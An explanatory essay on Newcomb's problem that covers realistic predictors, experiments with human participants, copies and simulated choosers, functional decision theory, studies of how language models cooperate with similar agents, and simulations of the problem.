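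The difference matters most to a follower of CDT, who should take one box if her choice affects the contents. Neal reports that McKay (2004) arrived at the possibility of cheating through similar reasoning. McKay first considered whether someone facing a perfect predictor might conclude that her choice influences the past, but decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered cheating instead.

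A player can distinguish between the two explanations by letting a fair, unpredictable coin flip choose for her after the predictor has sealed the boxes. An honest predictor will then be right only about half the time. Its chance of being right ten times in a row is one in 1,024, and for 20 times in a row it is about one in a million. The cheat's record will stay perfect because he does not need to foresee the flip.

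If the successes continue, either somebody is changing the contents or the device was predictable. Neal's example of a method that only seems random is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You don't know the result until you do the sum, but anyone who has your number can do it first. A physical device that nobody has handled in advance is safer.

The player should also hide her randomising device. A cheat who saw her toss a coin might get half of those games wrong on purpose to look honest. Nozick's stipulation that the box is empty for anyone who randomises would also spoil the test, because there would be no forecasts to score. Neal sees no good reason for this stipulation. People often randomise in games, and he compares the stipulation to a rule that empties the box if the player uses logarithms.

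If players may randomise, however, they can sometimes infer the prediction from the probability they chose. Suppose half of them decide to one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the halves apart, and forecasts the more likely choice for each, will be right about 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The opaque box is then full whatever her randomising device selects, so EDT would advise her to ignore the device and take both boxes.

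If the record falls to one half, the player can rule out this kind of trickery, but she still has to look at the games in which people chose for themselves to find out whether the predictor has any skill.

### A predictor that someone could build

Neal quotes three of the philosophers who doubt that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie (1977) held that no conceivable situation satisfies everything in the natural reading of the case, and Ahmed calls the case "science-fictional" even when the predictor is only 90 percent accurate. José Luis Bermúdez (2018) examined supposed real-life examples and argued that none is a genuine Newcomb problem. He challenged his opponents to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires.

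Neal answers the challenge with a predictor that sorts people into categories. One example is people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These attributes need not cause the choice. Height, for instance, might help only because it correlates with sex. The predictor needs each category's share of the population and the proportion of its members who one-box. It then predicts one-boxing with some probability for each category.

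In general, if category i makes up a share w<sub>i</sub> of the population, a proportion q<sub>i</sub> of its members one-box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the accuracies are

r<sub>1</sub> = Σ p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ q<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>

r<sub>2</sub> = Σ (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)(1 − q<sub>i</sub>)w<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ (1 − q<sub>i</sub>)w<sub>i</sub>.

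Neal's simplest example has two categories. For 1,000 people, his proportions work out as follows.

| | Larger category | Smaller category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |

If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent). Neal wants the two accuracies to be equal, which the predictor can achieve by also forecasting one-boxing for a random 13.9 percent of the larger category. Both accuracies are then 77.0 percent, but their sum falls from 1.63 to 1.54, so the predictor is a little less informative. Only the sum matters for EDT, so the adjustment isn't needed to make the theories conflict.

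In another example, three categories make up 20, 30 and 50 percent of the population, and 80, 10 and 70 percent of their members, respectively, one-box. The best equal accuracy there is 70.7 percent. In a further example, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 percent one-box, and everybody else two-boxes. The best equal accuracy is then 94.1 percent. A predictor that always guessed "both" in that population would have a better overall record, 96 percent, despite having no skill.

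Neal chose these proportions for illustration, and a real predictor would have to find out the true ones. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, because answers to hypothetical questions often differ from real choices. Neal therefore imagines a rich and unscrupulous experimenter who persuades a sample of people that they are playing the real game against a predictor with an advertised accuracy. She might do this by bribing others to pose as satisfied past players. She records the sample's choices and calculates what accuracy the categories would allow. If that accuracy is lower than the advertised figure, she recruits new people and advertises a lower figure. When the two figures agree, she can start playing honestly.

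Twenty yes-or-no attributes would divide people into more than a million categories, too many to sample one by one. A statistical model that relates the attributes and the choice only in pairs would need 231 parameters. Neal suggests that such a model be used to group people by their estimated chance of one-boxing, and that the groups then be checked on a fresh sample.

He concedes that the procedure might never settle on an accuracy above 0.5005, because people's choices might become less predictable each time the experimenter lowered the accuracy she claimed. He thinks this is unlikely, and the low threshold supports his view, since one-boxers would only have to find the money slightly more often than two-boxers.

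The easier half of Bermúdez's challenge is whether the predictor is accurate. The other half is whether a rational player could believe that the accuracy applies to her. Neal works out what the player should believe about a predictor with 0.7 accuracy, depending on what she knows. Except where noted in the table, the player starts with no idea how common one-boxing is in either of two categories.

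| What the player knows | Confidence in the predictor if she one-boxes | If she two-boxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not which category she is in | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| She is in one of two equal categories | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| She is in a category with 80% of people | 0.717 | 0.717 | 1.434 |
| She is in a category with 20% of people | 0.631 | 0.631 | 1.262 |
| She is in the 20% category and expects two-boxing to be common, especially in the other one | 0.769 | 0.287 | 1.056 |
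| How often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for her category (p) | p | 1 − p | 1.000 |

Her choice is informative in the middle rows because she does not know how people in her category behave. She is one of them, so her choice is some evidence of how they behave, and the predictor relied on their behavior. In the last row she can learn nothing more from her choice, and she is in the same position as Cassandra's philosophy student.

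Neal counts the fourth and fifth rows as departures from his condition, and the fifth as a serious one. But by the sum test, EDT still recommends taking one box in both rows at the usual stakes. So the two theories can give different advice even in a case that is far from satisfying his equation.

Neal then supposes that the player has private knowledge, such as whether she has read Nozick or got a headache while thinking. If she belongs to a group that makes up a fifth of the population, her confidence in the predictor drops to about 0.56. Neal considers this kind of knowledge the greatest threat to his scheme. A player who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor working from her height and education could have foreseen it. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret.

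Bermúdez's further objection extends the tickle defence to any trait that makes people one-box by shaping their beliefs and desires. Neal answers that in Newcomb's problem everyone believes the same description and wants the same money, so the trait has to work through the way people reason from those beliefs to a choice. Decades of debate suggest that careful people reason differently from one another. This seems to me a good answer for a player who is still undecided.

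 A player who has already committed herself to a theory knows how she reasons, so her choice may tell her less.

Mackie's argument was about a predictor that is almost never wrong, so Neal's predictor does not refute it. Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts, which nobody can do at present. He makes plausible a weaker version of the problem, in which the predictor is right perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the time. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60 percent accuracy, and he would not have found that version puzzling. Neal expects that many people would still take only one box.

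### Experiments with human participants

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Forty participants first answered several dozen questions, many about prisoner's dilemmas, for points they could exchange for money. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in a final problem. The first box held 20 points and the second held either 250 or nothing. According to the instructions, 92 percent of those who had taken only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17 percent of those who had taken both. Twenty-six of the 40 (65 percent) took only the second box.

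No such program existed, which is one reason Neal denies that the experiment posed a real Newcomb problem. He also objects that the accuracies were unequal (92 and 83 percent), that only about a dollar was at stake, that participants had little time to think, and that nobody knows whether they thought the record applied to them. Ahmed's objection, a form of the tickle defence, is that participants may have believed the program detected their initial inclinations, which they already knew. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

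EDT still recommends one-boxing even though the accuracies are unequal, because they sum to 1.75 and, with these prizes, the sum only needs to exceed 1.08. If participants believed the instructions, the experiment is fair evidence of how people choose when they trust a predictor, despite the deception, but it is no evidence that anyone could build one. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. But they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

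People's choices also depend on how the experimenter presents the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments about a game show whose predicting machine has made two million forecasts without an error. In the first, 84.8 percent of 99 participants one-boxed, compared with 33.7 percent of 92 in the second. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine works from information it collects before the show. It also tested participants on what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about correct forecasts. The paper attributes the reversal mainly to those extra questions, which remind people that whether the money is there has already been settled.

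That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers changed both things at once and recruited from a different website. They also excluded about 70 percent of the people they recruited, which left mostly those who could pass every test of attention and comprehension, and the choices were hypothetical.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used real money and an AI system as the supposed predictor. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, and the researchers gave no information about the predictor's accuracy. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants one-boxed when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, with 601 participants, 42 to 45 percent one-boxed with the AI and 15.3 percent with a random generator. Chatting with a language model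 beforehand made no significant difference.

The AI in the first study labeled every participant a one-boxer instead of predicting individual choices. It was therefore right only about the participants who one-boxed, and each of them lost a dollar.

Naito and Shirado interpret the results as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy make this doubtful. On average, those who faced the AI in the second study thought it would match their choice about 62 percent of the time, and the estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly. With prizes of $1 and $3, and a predictor that is equally accurate for both choices, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62 percent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. Some participants no doubt had higher estimates, but a typical participant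 who followed EDT would have taken both boxes. The result does support Neal against Nozick, since many people gave up the sure dollar even though participants thought the predictor was only modestly accurate.

The same experiments give a little evidence about which categories a predictor could use. In exploratory analyses of the first two studies, demographic variables and beliefs about free will had no association with the choice. People who knew more about AI and people who liked taking risks were more likely to one-box. A category predictor might therefore do better using AI knowledge and risk attitudes than demographics.

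In their fourth study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds and see the result of each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the rest. The AI's overall accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, because people who kept finding an empty box began to take both boxes.

If an observer pooled the two groups, checking accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers would not reveal that the AI had predicted nothing. From the published percentages, about 49 of the 80 one-boxers in the last round had a full box (61 percent), compared with 51 of the 121 two-boxers (42 percent). This difference looks like skill, but it arose because the earlier forecasts had influenced the choices. Within each group, every player's box had the same contents. To detect this, the observer would have to separate the groups or look only at first rounds.

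Other researchers have made genuine forecasts of human choices. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that algorithms were significantly better than human viewers at predicting whether contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* would cooperate or defect. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes a model, BEAST-GB, that predicts choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, including in kinds of experiment it was not trained on. The forecasts did not determine what people could win in either study.

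*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* comes closest to a working predictor. The researchers recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while they read the instructions and while they decided, and used the movements to predict their choices with 73 percent accuracy. That figure alone doesn't establish skill, because always guessing the more popular choice would be just as accurate if 73 percent of participants made it. A forecast from movements during the instructions could come before the boxes are sealed, but one from movements during the decision would come too late, because Neal requires that players have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box. If the predictor waits to see which way a player is leaning, the player's deliberation can affect the contents, and even a follower of CDT has a reason to lean towards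 taking one box.

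## Checking claims about copies and simulated people

People trust a predictor because of its record, but you don't need a record to predict what an exact copy of yourself will choose. If another agent runs your decision procedure on the same information, you can work out that it will choose as you do. Dilemmas about copies rely on this claim, which is based on understanding the procedure. The reasoning is sound, but real copies often differ in their procedure or their information.

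### Why copies choose alike

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The copy runs the same decision procedure as you.
2. It receives the same input.
3. Nothing random enters the procedure, so the same input always produces the same output.
4. Therefore, the copy's output is the same as yours.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and observation can provide evidence for or against each premise. If the two agents are computer programs, an engineer can compare their files, log each program's inputs, and run one program repeatedly to see whether its answer changes.

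In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a study of cooperation between language models, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note that two AI agents are exact copies only if they share the underlying model, the numerical precision at which it runs, the software that manages it and the instructions in the prompt. Two agents with the same brand name may differ in any of these, so they may follow different procedures.

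Copies that run the same procedure may still receive different inputs. Suppose the procedure is "cooperate if the lamp is green, otherwise defect." If one room has a green lamp and the other a red one, exact copies will make opposite choices. Telling each copy which one it is can have the same effect. If one screen reads "Player 1" and the other "Player 2", a procedure that uses the label can lead the copies to choose differently. A procedure that ignores the label will still give matching answers, but someone has to inspect or test it to find out that it ignores the label.

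Randomness can also make copies choose differently. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. Kundu and colleagues left this randomness on. In one of their games, one run of Claude Haiku 4.5 decided to defect after reasoning about the choice, while another run with the same instructions reasoned its way to cooperating. If both copies used the same random draws, they would make the same choice again.

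### How alike the copies have to be

Suppose you and a copy play a prisoner's dilemma for points, and each of you cares only about your own score.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as you, whichever choice that is. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3p, since you get 3 points if the copy matches you and nothing otherwise. Defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore better when

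3p > 5 − 4p,

which gives p > 5/7, or about 71.4 percent. With the earlier million-dollar payoffs, the threshold was only 0.5005.

For CDT, let q be your probability that the copy cooperates, which is the same whether you cooperate or defect. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q points, whatever q is, and p does not enter the calculation. Even a follower of CDT who is certain that the copy will match her defects, expecting the copy to defect too and to leave with 1 point herself. Followers of EDT and CDT could therefore inspect the copies together, agree exactly on p, and still disagree about what to do.

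A high overall rate of matching is not enough for EDT, just as a predictor's overall success rate was not. If the copy matches cooperators with probability m<sub>C</sub> and defectors with probability m<sub>D</sub>, EDT favours cooperating when 3m<sub>C</sub> + 4m<sub>D</sub> > 5. Suppose you know that you and your copy each cooperate with probability 0.9, independently. You will match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), well above 5/7. But you learn nothing new about the copy from your own choice, because it cooperates 90 percent of the time whatever you do. So m<sub>C</sub> is 0.9 and m<sub>D</sub> is 0.1, which makes the left-hand side only 3.1, and EDT favours defecting.

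As with a predictor that sorts people into categories, your choice is more informative when you don't know how agents like you behave. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who come from the same population and face a prisoner's dilemma with the million-dollar payoffs. Alice doesn't know what fraction of that population cooperates. Neal calculates that, under EDT, she should cooperate if she knows less than she would after watching about 1,000 of its members split evenly between the two choices.

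With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, EDT recommends that Alice defect. Even if she begins by treating every possible fraction of cooperators as equally likely, her own choice gives her only a 2/3 probability that Sue will match it, and EDT recommends cooperating only if that probability is above 5/7. To cooperate at these stakes, a follower of EDT would need a better reason to expect a match than Sue's being a similar sort of person, such as a shared decision procedure.

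### Predicting a choice by simulating the chooser

The most accurate predictor imaginable would run a copy of you. Neal argues that no other kind could be right 9,999 times in 10,000, because some people's choices depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Sorting people into categories can support more modest accuracy but would miss such details. The predictor would have to simulate your thoughts and the room around you.

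He assumes *functionalism* about consciousness, the view that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of you is itself a conscious person. Its thoughts would be just like yours, so you can't tell as you deliberate whether you are the real participant or the simulated one.

If you are the simulated participant, the predictor has not yet filled the real opaque box, and your choice determines what it will put there. The table shows what the real participant receives in each case.

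| | You are real; simulation took one | You are real; simulation took both | You are simulated; real person takes one | You are simulated; real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Effect of taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better only if you are real. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that you want the real participant to be rich whichever one you are. On CDT, the advantage of taking one box is then

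0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

So a follower of CDT takes one box because of an ordinary effect that runs forward in time. The exact probabilities matter little, since one-boxing is better as long as the chance that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

EDT also recommends one box. Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, roughly twice the figure under CDT. The EDT figure is higher because it includes the gain from the other participant's probable matching choice, while the CDT figure includes only what your own choice causes.

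CDT's advice changes if the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. A simulated participant can then affect the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. If you were sure that all the others would take one box, your choice as a simulation would make no difference, so under CDT you should take both in case you are real. Neal finds that the best policy is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which has an expected gain of eight cents over always taking one box. He mentions this result because it counts against treating the real and simulated participants as one person who necessarily makes a single choice, an idea that he suspects lies behind some arguments for one-boxing.

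The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already published a shorter version of the argument in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a perfect predictor contains another you, so you can't know which one you are and should take one box. He supports the definition by claiming that the prediction is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could make it could predict everything else about you. For instance, you might recall a counsellor at a childhood summer camp, count the letters in some words connected with the memory, and take one box because the total is odd. A predictor would have to know about the camp to foresee this.

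Aaronson stipulates in his definition what Neal derives from functionalism. Neal also calculates the expected values and considers what happens when the simulation is imperfect or the simulated person does not care about the real one.

### Which premises could have evidence

The claim that near-perfect prediction requires a full simulation is the easiest to test. A predictor that used only a questionnaire and was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would refute it. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling. The commenter later pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

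The commenter seems right about people with settled views. Aaronson's example shows that a person can make herself hard to predict, though most people may never do so. But if a predictor were perfect with most people and no better than a coin toss with the rest, it could reach an accuracy of 0.9999 only if the rest made up no more than 2 in 10,000. We would need to observe careful deliberators to learn whether they are that uniform, and the disagreements over Newcomb's problem suggest that they are not.

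It's also unclear whether anyone could build such a simulation of a person. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly, as Neal notes, but a less detailed copy might be enough if thought doesn't depend on the finest details of the brain. He suspects that a simulation could be conscious and very similar to the participant but still, for some people, have a significant chance of choosing differently.

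He grants that an artificial intelligence on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy. If its surroundings were artificial too, a predictor could run the copy on a faster machine and forecast the choice perfectly. But he does not assume that an AI in this position should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

Functionalism is much harder to test, because a conscious simulation and an unconscious one would make the same choice and give the same answer when asked whether they were conscious. But if simulations are not conscious, a participant who knows that she is conscious also knows that she is real. She would then have no reason to think that her choice affects what is in the box, and Neal would have her take both boxes.

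Evidence could help a participant judge whether she is real or simulated. She might learn that the predictor runs one simulation or fifty, or that it stops each one before the moment of choice. But the figure of one half comes from the assumption that a person who can't tell two situations apart should consider them equally likely, not from a count of past cases. If she found a sign that distinguished the simulation from reality, the real and simulated participants would have different inputs, and the prediction could fail. For example, she might take one box if she saw the sign of a simulation and both boxes otherwise.

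The remaining premise is that a simulated participant would care about the real one's winnings. A researcher could at least ask people what they would want. Aaronson assumes the premise as part of the problem. Neal defends it, arguing that indifference would be bizarre because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is sure which one she is. The concern can be slight. If a participant is equally likely to be real or simulated, the simulated one need only value a dollar for the real one at more than a tenth of a cent. But if she doesn't care at all, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT again advises taking both boxes.

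This premise also explains why a follower of CDT can one-box for the sake of a real participant and still defect against a copy in the standard prisoner's dilemma, which stipulates that each player cares only about her own payoff.

Neal concedes that some people will refuse to call his case a Newcomb problem, because the participant in a Newcomb problem is supposed to know that the boxes have already been filled. He would reply that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is then impossible. Either way, he thinks the pull towards one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor gives no reason to reject CDT. That conclusion depends on his claim that only a simulation could be so accurate. Someone who imagines a near-perfect predictor that works another way still faces the original disagreement.

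### Does a match give you control?

Functional decision theorists claim that a copy's output matches yours, which follows from the argument about procedures and inputs. They also claim that you *control* what the copy does because, as Isaacs and Levinstein explain, these theorists hold that you control your procedure's output.

The best case for control starts from exact copies with no randomness, where the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A follower of CDT still compares defecting with cooperating while holding the copy's choice fixed, so one of the outcomes she compares is always impossible. It seems strange to take 1 point instead of 3 because of outcomes that could not happen.

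If you can control the movement of your own hand even though earlier causes fixed it, then something can be already fixed and still be within your control. This is a reply to the objection that you can't control your copy's choice because its program already determines it, since the same program determines your choice too. Aaronson makes a similar point about the predictor's simulation. He writes that how your free will could influence the simulation's output is mysterious, but no more so than how it could influence the output of your own brain.

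The best case against control concerns what an agent must imagine to follow FDT. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that she considers what would happen if FDT recommended one-boxing to everyone who follows it, rather than what would happen if she took one box. That can mean supposing something logically impossible.

Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove something by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, including absurdities. On that approach, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing impossible things more selectively. He also doubts that the agent's degrees of belief would still obey the laws of probability, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something it rules out.

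Schwarz adds an objection from ordinary language. Suppose the box is empty and nothing you do affects its contents. If someone asks what would happen if you took only that box, the natural answer is that you would get an empty box. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, the question can also be read so that the answer is that you would get a million, because the predictor would have foreseen your choice.

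An experiment could not settle this disagreement between CDT and FDT. If an engineer overrode the answer of one copy of a program just before it appeared, the other copy's answer would stay the same. If she edited the program before copying it, both answers would change. Followers of both theories would predict these results correctly. They disagree about whether a decision is more like overriding one answer or changing the shared program.

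The case for control is strongest with exact copies, because we can compare the two outcomes that could occur without calculating what an impossible supposition implies. The case is weaker when the other agent runs a similar procedure rather than the same one. A follower of FDT then needs to know how much the other agent's output would have differed if hers had, and there is no accepted theory for working this out. A follower of EDT avoids the question because she needs only the probability that their outputs match, and she can cooperate without believing that she controls anything.

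Schwarz observes that a follower of CDT will also cooperate if each twin cares about the other's punishment as much as her own, because staying silent is then the dominant choice. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such players would compare totals, and cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. But this changes what the players want, so it doesn't show what a purely selfish agent should do against a copy. Schwarz calls FDT's advice insane in both the twin case and a case of blackmail, but concedes that in the blackmail case neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

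### How language models treat similar agents

Researchers can run two copies of a language model, which they can't do with a person. Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models play when told how similar the other player is to them. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage "similar to yours", from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten responses from each model at each step.

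| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%; cooperate fully from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most (70%) at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout; cooperation rises slowly |

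When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time, so the score changed what most of them chose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were not being generous. Another language model checked this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It found the pursuit of individual payoff in all conditions, but almost never found concern for the players' total payoff. The argument that similar players are likely to decide alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of responses. We would expect this from selfish players who reason as EDT recommends, although a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

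When the score was 100 percent, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, that both players reason alike, and that both will therefore defect. Most of the other models also reasoned from the match between the players, but concluded that they should cooperate. The models disagree in the same way as followers of CDT and EDT, even though the instructions stipulated the facts.

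A score of 60 percent is ambiguous. It could mean that the other player makes the same choice as you 60 percent of the time. On that reading, with these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the score is above 75 percent. It could also mean that the other player has a 60 percent chance of following whatever you decide and otherwise decides independently. Let b be the chance that they follow you, and let r be the probability that they cooperate when deciding independently. Cooperating is then worth 2b + (1 − b) × 2r, and defecting is worth b + (1 − b) × (1 + 2r). The difference is 2b − 1, so cooperating is better whenever b is above one half.

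Kundu and colleagues build a formal theory on the second interpretation. In their *similarity equilibrium*, no player can gain by switching strategies if each other player would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. When b is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for everyone. The models usually reasoned this way, though a few responses assumed that a player who did not match would do the opposite.

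The theory predicts some of the behaviour well. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating around the predicted 50 percent. The researchers then raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and to 10 points, and gave a lone defector one point more than that. These changes lower the predicted threshold to 20 and 10 percent respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached a level between 10 and 30 percent.

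Other results are hard to explain with any decision theory. When the instructions gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Claude defected at every score, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. In another test, the instructions described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either model. Such a score is no evidence about the other player's choice, so under EDT it is no reason to cooperate. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the scores as noise, yet at a score of 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Some of the cooperation is apparently a response to the word "similar" rather than to evidence of a match.

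The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from how the models answered existing sets of questions. One set, which Oesterheld and four co-authors compiled, covers Newcomb-like problems and tests whether a model leans towards CDT or EDT. Some of its questions are directly about dealing with similar agents. Kundu and colleagues drew 150 questions at random from this set and scored each pair of models by how often their answers agreed. When the models played with these scores, they averaged 1.43 points, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. They averaged 1.71 with scores from a personality test and 1.02 with scores from a very difficult academic exam, on which the models often disagreed.

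When the researchers varied the score and its stated source independently, the source made little difference, even though we might expect agreement about Newcomb-like problems to be especially good evidence that two models will choose alike in a prisoner's dilemma. The lower average for the Newcomb-like questions therefore seems to reflect lower scores rather than the models' judgement about which questions matter.

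According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld and his co-authors first found that more capable models hold attitudes more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found the same correlation. This is evidence about how models change as they improve. To treat it as evidence for EDT, we would need a reason to think that the skills these models gain also make them better at judging whether EDT is correct, a question with no agreed answer to check them against. More capable models might instead have absorbed more writing that favours EDT, or their training might have encouraged cooperation.

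Kundu and colleagues offer their theory mainly as a description of how models behave, and they doubt that their work can settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason this way. They point out that a follower of CDT who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score.

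## Simulating Newcomb's problem and reading the results

Anyone who accepts a description of Newcomb's problem can turn it into a short program and run it on thousands of imaginary players. One-boxers and two-boxers can both cite the same run to support their advice, because they compare different things in it.

### A program in five steps

1. Create 10,000 players. Give 5,000 of them the rule "take one box" and the other 5,000 the rule "take both boxes".
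2. For each player, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.9, record a forecast that matches the player's rule. Otherwise, record the opposite forecast.
3. Put $1,000,000 in the player's opaque box if the forecast is one-boxing, and leave it empty if the forecast is two-boxing.
4. Have the player choose as the rule dictates.
5. Pay the player, then average the payments for each choice.

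The expected results are as follows.

| | Full boxes | Empty boxes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 one-boxers | 4,500 | 500 | $900,000 |
| 5,000 two-boxers | 500 | 4,500 | $101,000 |

In any one run, the number of full boxes in each group is typically about 20 above or below these figures, which shifts the gap between the averages by roughly $6,000.

### Three readings of the same run

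For the observed comparison, the programmer changes nothing and subtracts one average from the other. One-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000.

To compare the acts, she goes back to step 4, when the boxes are already full or empty, and makes every player choose the other option. The one-boxers' average rises to $901,000 and the two-boxers' falls to $100,000. Each player does $1,000 better with both boxes. In real life nobody can see what the same player would have won with the other choice, but a programmer can save the contents of the box and run the last two steps twice. She can do this only because she wrote step 3 so that the contents depend on the forecast and not on step 4, so the run doesn't test whether a choice can affect a sealed box.

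To compare the rules, she goes back to step 1 and changes them before any forecast exists. If all 10,000 players have the one-boxing rule, about 9,000 boxes are full and the average is $900,000. If they all have the two-boxing rule, about 1,000 are full and the average is $101,000. The one-boxing rule yields $799,000 more on average.

Unlike the act comparison, this is true only on average. Suppose the programmer keeps each player's random number when she changes the rule. A player whom the predictor gets right wins $999,000 more with the one-boxing rule, but a player whom it gets wrong wins $1,001,000 less. The average effect is

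0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $799,000.

The observed comparison and the rule comparison agree here because step 1 assigns the rules independently of anything else that affects the winnings. They can differ when something else influences both the choice and the outcome, as the lesion does in the smoking lesion problem.

It is easy to build one of these comparisons into a simulation without remarking on it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a simulated Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is its probability p of one-boxing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is ten times that probability, plus 1 − p for the small prize. Moving from p = 0 to p = 1 therefore changes the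 reward by

10(2α − 1) − 1,

which is positive when α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

The paper reports the same threshold and concludes that its agent picks the best action "for the correct reason". But the threshold follows from the programmer's decision to let the policy determine the forecast. If the programmer instead varied the choice after the forecast was made, two-boxing would earn 1 more than one-boxing at every level of accuracy.

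### Greene's experimental approach

Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents decision theories and a scientist who tests them. An experiment shows how one thing, the dependent variable, changes when the experimenter varies another, the independent variable. In Newcomb's problem the dependent variable is money. Greene argues that for people who care about causes, the real disagreement is over the independent variable. He calls the usual framing, as a dispute over how to define expected utility, "a needless distraction". If the independent variable is the act, two-boxing wins by $1,000, but if it is the decision theory, theories that recommend one-boxing win by a large margin.

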